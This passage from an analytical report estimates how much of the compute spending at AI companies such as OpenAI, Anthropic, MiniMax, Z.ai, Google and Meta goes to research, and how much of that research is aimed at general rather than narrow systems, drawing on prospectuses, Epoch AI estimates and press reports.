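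The totals for 2025 are firmer. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and the Financial Times verified his reporting. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion but, as with Anthropic, net loss is the wrong figure to use for judging research.

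Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Microsoft also received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. These payments suggest that computing was a very large part of OpenAI's costs, but they don't show how much of it went to training new models and how much to answering customers' questions. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, and Anthropic spent about $2.75, so neither was close to covering its costs from sales.

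### MiniMax and Z.ai

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts to list their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI used their listing documents to separate spending on research compute from spending on inference. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference, so research was about 79% of the combined total. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference, so research was about 95%.

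Z.ai's share is so high because it had few sales to support, with revenue of $27 million for the half-year. A laboratory with no customers would have a research share of 100%, so a high share can reflect a small business as much as a strong commitment to research. The laboratories rank very differently by dollars spent. Over the same six months, Anthropic spent more than six times as much as Z.ai on training, research and internal use.

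According to their accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and Z.ai spent $72 million, or about 15% and 23% of their total expenses. Each spent more than twice as much on research compute as on all its employees. At least for these companies, a study that counted only researchers would miss most of the cost of research.

### The four companies compared

Independent accountants have audited the annual accounts in Anthropic's prospectus, but Rijo notes that its figures for parts of 2026 are unaudited. The US securities regulator does not vouch for any of these figures. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still warned that its information was incomplete and might change.

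Besides the research share, the table shows how much each company spent on research compute per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's research figures include internal use.

| Company and period | Total compute | Research share of compute | Research compute per $1 of revenue | Source | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $6.8 billion | About 74% | About $1.35 | Epoch AI, from press reports | No; partly projections |
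| OpenAI, 2025 | Unknown; all costs were $34 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Cape Fear Advisors, on leaked accounts | Yes, reportedly |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | At least 52% | At least $1.03 | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus | No; part-year figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least 66% | At least $0.36 | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus | No; part-year figures |
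| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | About 79% | About $2.70 | Epoch AI, from the listing document | Epoch AI does not say |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | About 95% | About $6.80 | Epoch AI, from the listing document | Epoch AI does not say |

Research took a larger share of Anthropic's computing in 2026 than in 2025, but it cost far less relative to revenue. In early 2025 the company's research compute cost more than its entire revenue, so investors had to pay for it. By early 2026 it cost a little over a third of revenue. If that lasts, Anthropic could keep expanding its research with much less help from investors, but the operating loss in the third quarter is a reason not to assume it will.

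The figures also cover different periods, which matters a great deal in a business that can grow fourteenfold in a year. OpenAI's 74% is for 2024 and Anthropic's 66% is for early 2026, so they don't show that OpenAI is now more devoted to research. Only Anthropic and Z.ai have figures in the table for the same period, and they were at very different stages.

### Testing an estimate against the prospectus

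Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 spending from articles in The Information. It put research compute at $4.1 billion and inference at $2.7 billion, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. Epoch AI expected these figures to be close to the final ones because the articles appeared near the end of the year, but it called its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

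The figures in the prospectus were higher. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and $12.65 billion in total, according to Reuters, which saw a copy in September (*Anthropic's IPO filings*, 2026). Epoch AI's estimates were about 7% too low for compute and about 23% too low for total expenses. Its revenue estimate of $4.5 billion was very close to the reported figure of nearly $4.6 billion.

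Most of the error was in costs other than computing. Epoch AI left $2.9 billion for these, while the prospectus implies about $5.3 billion. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI calculated total costs by adding Anthropic's revenue to a projected EBITDA loss of $5.2 billion. EBITDA excludes interest, tax, and the gradual write-down of assets such as equipment, and companies often exclude the cost of paying employees in shares as well. The Information had also described the projection as "optimistic". Anthropic's actual operating loss for the year was more than $8 billion.

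Other figures from the prospectus allow a partial check of the division between research and inference, which can't be checked directly from Reuters' totals. Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2025. For Epoch AI's full-year figure of $2.7 billion to be right, Anthropic must have kept about 51% of its revenue after serving costs in the second half. That is plausible, since it falls between the 12% Anthropic kept in the first half of 2025 and the 85% it kept in the first half of 2026.

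Epoch AI's figures imply that research used 60% of the year's compute, but they miss about $0.5 billion of computing that could have gone to either research or inference. Research's share would be 56% if all of that went to inference and 63% if it all went to research, so the omission alone would change the share by only a few percentage points.

Shares of total spending are much less reliable. Research compute was 42% of Anthropic's total spending in 2025 according to Epoch AI's figures, but the same $4.1 billion is only 32% of the total in the prospectus. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is safer in this respect because it covers only computing. However, the OpenAI figures came from different documents and included a forecast for a quarter of the year, so one successful check on Anthropic's computing bill doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

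## How much of that research is aimed at general systems?

None of the leading AI companies publishes the share of its research that goes to general systems. Outsiders can sort a company's released models into general and narrow, and estimate what each cost to train. But training those models accounts for only a small part of research spending, and there is almost no public information about the rest.

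### What the released models cost to train

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Because a company pays for training some months before it releases the model, they matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months that began one quarter later.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their research bills when they listed their shares, but companies rarely say what a single training run cost. For most models, Denain and Wu therefore started from the number of operations that went into the training and converted it into dollars:

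cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

For example, training a model might need 3 × 10^24 operations, on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800. At 25% utilisation, each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second, so the training takes about 3.4 million chip-hours. A company with 2,000 chips would need ten weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, the training costs about $6.7 million.

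Outsiders don't know the actual utilisation or price. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same model could cost from $3.6 million to $16.9 million. Reinforcement learning is even harder to price because it keeps chips less busy. They give its utilisation as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make the same work two to five times as expensive.

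Epoch AI estimated the training cost of GPT-4.5, the most expensive model in the OpenAI estimate, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. It thinks OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days. For example, a run with 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2.10 an hour per chip would cost about $390 million. That is most of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI's estimate implies for all of OpenAI's final training runs in the period.

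The research totals are uncertain too. Final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's research compute if the company spread part of its bill over four years, rather than the two Epoch AI assumed, and 12% if it did not spread the cost at all. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers of computing power, not its own equipment, so its true percentage is probably below 12.3%.

None of these corrections would bring final runs close to half of the spending. Their share would be somewhat larger if we counted operations instead of dollars, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

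Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, they draw no firm conclusion about the reason. But even a company that can copy its rivals seems to spend most of its research compute on finding out what to train.

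### Sorting the released models

A single product, the video generator Hailuo, makes a large difference to the result for MiniMax. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 accounted for about $18 million, or roughly 40%, of the company's spending on final training runs. They find this estimate reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If we count Hailuo as narrow and everything else MiniMax released as general, about 60% of its spending on final training runs went to general models.

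When Denain and Wu removed the whole Hailuo family from the training costs, final runs fell from 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute to 12.2%. The figures don't match exactly, because taking 40% away from 22.6% would leave 13.6%, while $18 million is about 56% of the $32 million spent on final runs. Each published figure is the median of a simulation with 50,000 draws, and the medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole. Hailuo's share of the final runs is between 40% and 56%, depending on the figures used, which leaves 44% to 60% for general models.

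The 12.2% is also too low for MiniMax's other models, because it leaves out the training of Hailuo but still counts the experiments that led to it in the research total. If Hailuo used 40% of all MiniMax's research compute, the ratio for the remaining models would be about 20%. Denain and Wu acknowledge that 12.2% is a lower bound and note that without Hailuo, MiniMax looks much more like OpenAI. Much of that resemblance may come from excluding Hailuo's training but not its experiments.

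OpenAI's main candidate for a narrow system in 2024 was Sora Turbo, another video generator. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, which would cost between $2 million and $225 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. The geometric midpoint, about $22 million, would be about 5% of OpenAI's spending on final training runs, and the top of the range would be about a third.

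OpenAI's image generator, its search tool and an agent that operates a computer were all updates of GPT-4o, a general model. If models built on a general model count as general, about 95% of OpenAI's final training spending in this period went to general models, though the share could have been two-thirds.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. It shut down the app and website on 26 April and planned to end outside programmers' access on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

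OpenAI shut down its Sora video app to concentrate its staff and computers on fewer projects, Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%. Field (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* that Sora seemed to have used a "massive amount of compute without the financial return to justify it". *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was moving resources to more profitable investments. VPNCentral's *OpenAI scales back Sora as it retires older video tools* cites a Reuters report that coding and services for businesses would benefit.

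Closing Sora, its video generator, should raise the share of OpenAI's research that goes to general models. But the reported motive was money, so a higher share would be poor evidence that OpenAI had become more committed to AGI. OpenAI also told Axios that the Sora team would continue to study "world simulation" to advance robotics. This means building models that predict how objects move and interact, which is arguably closer to general intelligence than making short clips for a social network. OpenAI has not said how much computing power the team has.

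### The research that nobody outside can sort

Most research spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. A shelved model might have been a narrow system that didn't sell or a general one that cost too much to run, and outsiders usually don't learn that it existed.

Many experiments would be hard to classify even with full access to a company's records. For example, a researcher might train a small model to test a new way of ordering the training data. If the method works, the company might use it in its next chatbot, its coding agent and its video generator, so any decision about how much of the experiment to count as "general" would be arbitrary.

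Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a related difficulty. When a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the cost of training the large model should also count toward the small one. If the large model is general and the small one narrow, the same spending could be classified as research on either general or narrow systems.

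Computing power also moves between projects within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning it analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these chips. A breakdown of OpenAI's research from one week could therefore be badly wrong for the next.

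Outsiders also can't judge the direction of research from the cost of the final training runs. GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's spending on research compute was heading from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to projections that Epoch AI used. The likely drop in training compute came from a change of method. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, but around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason that made extra post-training far more useful.

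In Epoch AI's round-number example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. But OpenAI had to run many experiments to make the new method work, so the research behind its main general-purpose model probably became more expensive even as the final training run became cheaper. Anyone who tracked only the final runs would have concluded that general research was shrinking when it was probably growing.

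### Research compute and long-term research

Research aimed at general systems need not be long-term. An AI laboratory can spend billions on experiments that improve next quarter's chatbot, and all of it will count as research compute. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from model versions less than six months old. Much of what AI companies call research resembles a carmaker's work on next year's model, although someone who hears that a company spends three-quarters of its computing budget on research may imagine speculative work that could take a decade to produce results.

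OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejects this account of his company. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". The Irish Times republished the report as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). If he meant a majority of all OpenAI's compute, and research still used about 74% of it, as in 2024, then at least two-thirds of research compute would go to long-term work.

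But ten current and former employees told the same newspaper that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Its researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those who worked on anything other than language models often received none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected.

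Both accounts can be true, because Chen described the work as "exploring long-horizon questions beyond any single product". A better training method for language models fits that description, even if it reaches ChatGPT within months. Chen has an interest in reassuring investors and recruits, and people who left a company over its strategy are not neutral either. But the employees described specific decisions about resources, while Chen did not define the work clearly enough for anyone to check his claim.

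Whether research is long-term and whether it is aimed at general systems are separate questions, as Jerry Tworek's case shows. Tworek led OpenAI's work on reasoning and left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew, but the leadership refused him more computing power and staff. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing design of language models was more promising.

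Tworek's project was aimed at general systems. He was trying to add the ability to store new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires and for which they gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. OpenAI turned down this long-term project in favour of language models, which are also general and which it can sell sooner. Decisions like this probably raise the share of research that counts as general and leave fewer attempts at a fundamentally new kind of system.

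### Is coding narrow or general?

The estimate depends most on whether coding research counts as work on general systems, because coding is both a product in high demand and the way the companies have chosen to automate their own research.

One argument for calling this research narrow is that AI companies train their models heavily on programming because customers want it, just as a law firm hires tax specialists. Anthropic's coding agent alone accounts for 4.5% of all public contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, or about 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding when OpenAI was developing GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks this commercial pressure was one reason OpenAI did not wait to train a larger model. Programming also suits reinforcement learning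 unusually well, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Skill gained this way may not carry over to work with no such check, such as negotiating a contract or managing a team.

The opposing argument is that AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so a system that could do all of this would help its developer build every later system, including those unrelated to programming. One test of this ability, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

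In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's Pachocki predicted that the company would have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and one that could do more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called AI that can do research to improve itself a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. OpenAI sees its coding agent, Codex, as an early version of the automated researcher, according to Arnett (2026), a summary of an interview with Pachocki in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

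In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

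OpenAI's staff already use coding agents so heavily that this is unlikely to be just a demonstration for investors. By mid-August, the median person in its research organisation used more than $600 of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That would be more than $150,000 over 250 working days, though the cost to OpenAI is presumably lower. Together, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending was doubling roughly every month.

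However, the same OpenAI post reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents wrote code, solved technical problems and monitored training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record can't be credited to the agents alone.

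Anthropic measures automation with its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, Claude had reached at least AL3, where it does large pieces under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

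Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called the index the "clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. The index is better evidence of who does the work than of how fast the work goes. If writing code takes half the time on a project and an agent does it instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. At Anthropic, human review of Claude's code has already become the new constraint.

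Both companies also chose what to measure and reported the results themselves. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Even a perfectly accurate index would not show what the research was for. A company that wanted only to sell better programming tools could use Claude to lead 26% of the work. OpenAI's target for 2028 is more relevant, because few customers need an automated AI researcher and the company has staked some of its reputation on a date. It therefore makes sense to count work on coding agents as general research when asking what these companies are trying to build. To estimate how much they would spend without that ambition, it makes more sense to count most of this work as product development, since they would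 surely train their models to program anyway.

### Other ways to measure the split

Counting staff avoids some of the problems with computing bills, but it gives little weight to the projects that use the most chips. OpenAI's research laboratory had about 500 people and ranked about 300 projects against one another, according to the description of a podcast interview with Chen, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). One project might occupy two people and a few machines, while another might take up a large part of a data centre. OpenAI also applies the label "researcher" loosely, to everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

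Job adverts show where a company wants to grow, which is often in sales and customer support. They leave out the well-known researchers whom companies recruit privately, and an advert for a research engineer may not specify which model the person will work on.

Counting publications would probably overstate how much of the research is narrow. A company can publish a system that predicts the shapes of proteins without helping rivals improve their chatbots, but it has good reason to keep a better way of training language models secret.

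Denain and Wu's work shows that databases of AI models are useful for estimating costs. But a simple count would give Hailuo 02 the same weight as any other model, even though it may have taken 40% of MiniMax's final training budget. Weighting each model by the computing power used to train it corrects this, but the database still omits the experiments and most unreleased models.

A breakdown from the companies themselves would be much better, and they have shown they can classify their work by purpose. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety, according to Raj. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Neither company has published a similar breakdown of work on general and narrow systems.

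### A range for the general share

The table applies different assumptions to OpenAI's 2024 research compute. It counts final runs as 9.6% of the total and Sora Turbo as 5% of those runs. The coding shares are invented because OpenAI has never published any.

| Assumption about the unseen research | How coding counts | General share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| None of it was general | General | About 9% |
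| Same mix as the released models | General | About 95% |
| Same mix, with a third of all research compute on coding | Narrow | About 62% |
| Same mix, with half of all research compute on coding | Narrow | About 45% |
| All of it was general | General | More than 99% |

Based on the released models alone, the share of research aimed at general systems could be almost anywhere between 9% and 99%. The lower end is not believable, because OpenAI would have had to spend more than $4 billion in a year on narrow research while nearly everything it released was general. The employees' accounts of how it allocated computing credits also suggest that most of the unseen work in 2025 was on language models. It is reasonable to assume that the unseen research resembled the released models. The share would then be about 45% to 95%, depending on how we count coding and whether it took as much as half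 of the research. If Sora Turbo's cost was at the top of its estimated range, the same assumptions would give about 17% to 67%.

That range is for 2024. Since then, OpenAI has closed Sora, put more effort into coding and, according to Epoch AI, committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, more than seven times its estimated bill for 2024. The share has probably risen if we count coding as general, but it may well have fallen if we count coding as narrow.

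Anthropic's business depends on one family of general models, so close to 100% of its research would be aimed at general systems if coding is included. If a third of its research went to coding, excluding that work would lower the share to about two-thirds. For MiniMax, the same method gives 44% to 60% with coding included. These estimates would not apply to Google, which also develops scientific systems such as AlphaFold.

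## How do the large technology companies divide their effort?

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, inside a company that also runs a search engine, sells adverts and rents computers to other businesses. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also fund their AI laboratories out of much larger businesses. Capital spending is a poor measure of how hard these companies are trying to build AGI, but people often use it because none of the four publishes separate accounts for its laboratory.

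### What capital spending pays for

Capital spending is money a company puts into things it will use for years, such as buildings, chips and networking equipment. In April 2026 Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of up to $725 billion for the year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. By late October the total was about $750 billion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

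A larger budget doesn't always buy more computing. Meta raised its spending plan in April partly because components had become more expensive. Alphabet spent $91 billion in 2025 after forecasting about $75 billion. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said at a conference in March 2026 that demand had been higher than expected, but also that faster construction can bring spending forward from a later year (Alphabet, 2026).

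Ashkenazi also said that Alphabet sets the budget by adding up how much computing its divisions and cloud customers want, working out the cost, and estimating the return. Those divisions include Search, Google Cloud and Waymo, its driverless-car company. They all build on Gemini, so Alphabet's spending on its general models is partly an investment in search. She expected about half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute, or slightly more, to go to the cloud business in 2026.

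A closer measure of Alphabet's research spending is the cost of its "Alphabet-level activities", which the company says mainly consist of shared AI research and development. These cost $16.76 billion in 2025, up from about $9.2 billion in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The figure includes some philanthropy, personnel and legal costs, and may leave out research closely tied to a product. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. By this measure the two companies' efforts were similar in size, although Alphabet's capital spending was nearly five times what OpenAI spent on research and development.

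Meta has told investors that it may use the same chips for superintelligence or for its core business. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted to build computing capacity early in case superintelligence arrived within a few years. If it took longer, he said, Meta would use the extra capacity in its core business, which could profitably use much more computing power (Meta, 2025). In the worst case, Meta would slow its construction for a while, Deccan Chronicle reported in *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year*. Some of Meta's capital spending is therefore a bet on superintelligence, but the chips could be used for advertising instead, and nobody can yet say which use will take up most of their capacity.

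### How much computing the laboratories get

Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's "first-pass guess" is that their frontier laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, each use roughly half of their parent company's share, which would together be about 15% of the world total.

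In September 2026 Epoch AI published a fuller model. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same speed on paper. For Google, it uses this formula:

DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + (1 − cloud share) × DeepMind's part of the rest

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Google's cloud business uses 50% of the company's AI compute. Epoch counts part of that half as DeepMind's because businesses pay Google Cloud to use Gemini. Its central estimates for DeepMind's share are 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. DeepMind therefore accounts for 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 46%, of Google's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%.

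Of these figures, only the 50% comes from Google. Epoch AI inferred the 35% partly from a comparison with Anthropic, which probably used fewer than a million H100-equivalents to serve all its customers and seemed to sell more AI to businesses than Google did. Business use of Gemini therefore probably took less than half of the cloud division's roughly two million. Epoch AI says the 57% involves "significant guesswork". One piece of evidence for it is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's computing capacity. If that is right and DeepMind's total is 46%, only 6% remains for serving all Gemini users and writing the AI summaries in Google Search, which seems too little. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or DeepMind's share is larger than Epoch AI's central estimate.

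Epoch AI estimates that Meta's superintelligence laboratory used 52% of the company's working chips, plus a small amount of rented capacity. It gives a range of 33% to 81%, which it describes as "vibe-sy". Meta had said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this included spending on things other than AI. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that 50% to 60% of Meta's chips ran recommender systems. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the computing power that Meta added that year to the superintelligence laboratory.

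The newer estimates put DeepMind at 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Meta's laboratory at just under a million. Together they would have had about 16% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. This is close to the earlier 15% but does little to confirm it, because both calculations assume that the laboratories get about half of their companies' computing power. The combined share would be about 10% if both laboratories were at the bottom of their ranges and about 26% if both were at the top.

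These figures also include the computing that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used roughly a million H100-equivalents for research, about 30% of the chips Google had running. Some of that went to scientific systems rather than Gemini. Epoch AI also has no firm rule for whether work on a video generator counts as frontier AI. On the central estimates, the two laboratories' research on general systems therefore took less than 15% of the world's AI compute, and probably much less.

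The table shows these shares next to each company's spending plan. S&P Global (2026) reports Alphabet's plan, about 60% of which was for servers and the rest for data centres and networking. Meta (2026) published its plan in October, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) gives a figure for Microsoft.

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Laboratory's estimated share of the company's AI compute, end of 2025 | Other large uses | Source for spending |
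|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 46% (32–67%) | Cloud customers, Search, YouTube, Waymo | S&amp;P Global |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 52% (33–81%) | Recommending adverts, posts and videos | Meta |
| Microsoft | About $175 billion | Unknown | Cloud customers, Copilot | LaC News24 |
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Unknown | Cloud customers, shopping, adverts | The Business Times |

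The company that owns the most chips may not have the best-equipped laboratory. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, more than any other company, yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which owns very little hardware, had slightly more computing power available than DeepMind. The ranges overlap so much that DeepMind could easily have had more.

### Gemini and science at Google DeepMind

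In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. It put Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, in charge of developing its "most capable and responsible general AI systems", and said this research would help power its next products. The merged laboratory's main work was therefore on general systems intended for commercial use from the start.

DeepMind is also the best-known developer of AI for science. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In 2023, DeepMind introduced GraphCast, which forecasts the weather ten days ahead, and GNoME, which generated 2.2 million new crystal structures as candidates for useful materials. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021, uses AI to look for drugs.

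These systems needed little computing to train compared with large language models. DeepMind reported training the second version of AlphaFold for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own chips, and GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,000 H100s. The scientific figures leave out failed experiments, and newer systems may be larger, but the gap is wide enough that scientific work could account for many of DeepMind's most famous results while using a small part of its computers. It probably takes a larger share of the staff, but Google doesn't publish a breakdown of either.

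In August 2026 Google reorganised DeepMind again. Hassabis gave up daily management to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over "Gemini model development, Frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams" (9to5Google, 2026), so he now runs both the research and the products that depend on it.

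Google made the change while it was late with its most powerful Gemini model, which it had planned to release in June. A source told Reuters that senior executives at Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because he had worked with them more closely than Hassabis had (Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026)). Some people who had worked with Hassabis felt that he put science ahead of near-term revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that many in the market regarded Google's coding products as an afterthought.

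However, Peers argues in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little, because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Google had also made him its chief AI architect in June 2025, responsible for AI-powered products. Peers is probably right that August 2026 was not a turning point, but the successive appointments since 2023 still point towards a focus on Gemini and the products built on it.

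### Meta's recommenders and its superintelligence unit

Meta's largest established use of AI is choosing which posts, videos and adverts to show. Its recommender systems are large transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, trained on thousands of chips. Meta credits them with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos in a year. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so gains like these can justify enormous spending on narrow AI.

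Meta's research group, FAIR, did more exploratory work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded it in 2013, and it became known for publishing its research openly. In June 2025 Meta brought its AI work together as Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had run Scale AI, a data company, and Meta spent about $15 billion on the deal that brought him in. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group building its frontier models. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

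Demand for computing also grew fastest at Meta's superintelligence unit. Meta told investors in October 2025 that AI for its core business, non-AI needs and the superintelligence unit would all add to capital spending in 2026, according to StatementDog's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). So Meta was moving towards general models while also expanding its recommenders.

The new unit's main results so far are Muse, a personal assistant released in September 2026, and Muse Wonder, a model released in October. Meta calls Muse Wonder its "first frontier model", although Epoch AI also describes the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, as frontier-scale. More than ten million people in the United States and Canada used the assistant in its first six weeks, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). Meta has held back a worldwide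 launch because the assistant needs so much computing power. Zuckerberg told analysts that the company was entering a "more operational phase" focused on scaling Muse up. If that succeeds, the superintelligence unit's models will use more of Meta's chips, but a growing share of that use will go to doing tasks for users, such as shopping and booking cinema tickets.

Meta's staff numbers would be a misleading measure of this shift. Its workforce fell by 15% to 66,775 in the year to September 2026, while its capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone. Meta also expects Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, more than Alphabet spent on shared AI research in 2025.

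### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon also develop large general models, but Epoch AI judges their efforts less mature than Google's or Meta's and does not know how much computing power they use. Both companies can sell AI without the best model, because their cloud customers can use models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Microsoft formed Suleyman's superintelligence team only in November 2025. A few months earlier, it had released a preview of its language model MAI-1, which it said it had trained on about 15,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft may have used up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's whole fleet to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. A quarter would have been more than 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A single training run isn't directly comparable to a permanent service, but the gap suggests that Microsoft's AI business relied far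 more on OpenAI's models than on its own.

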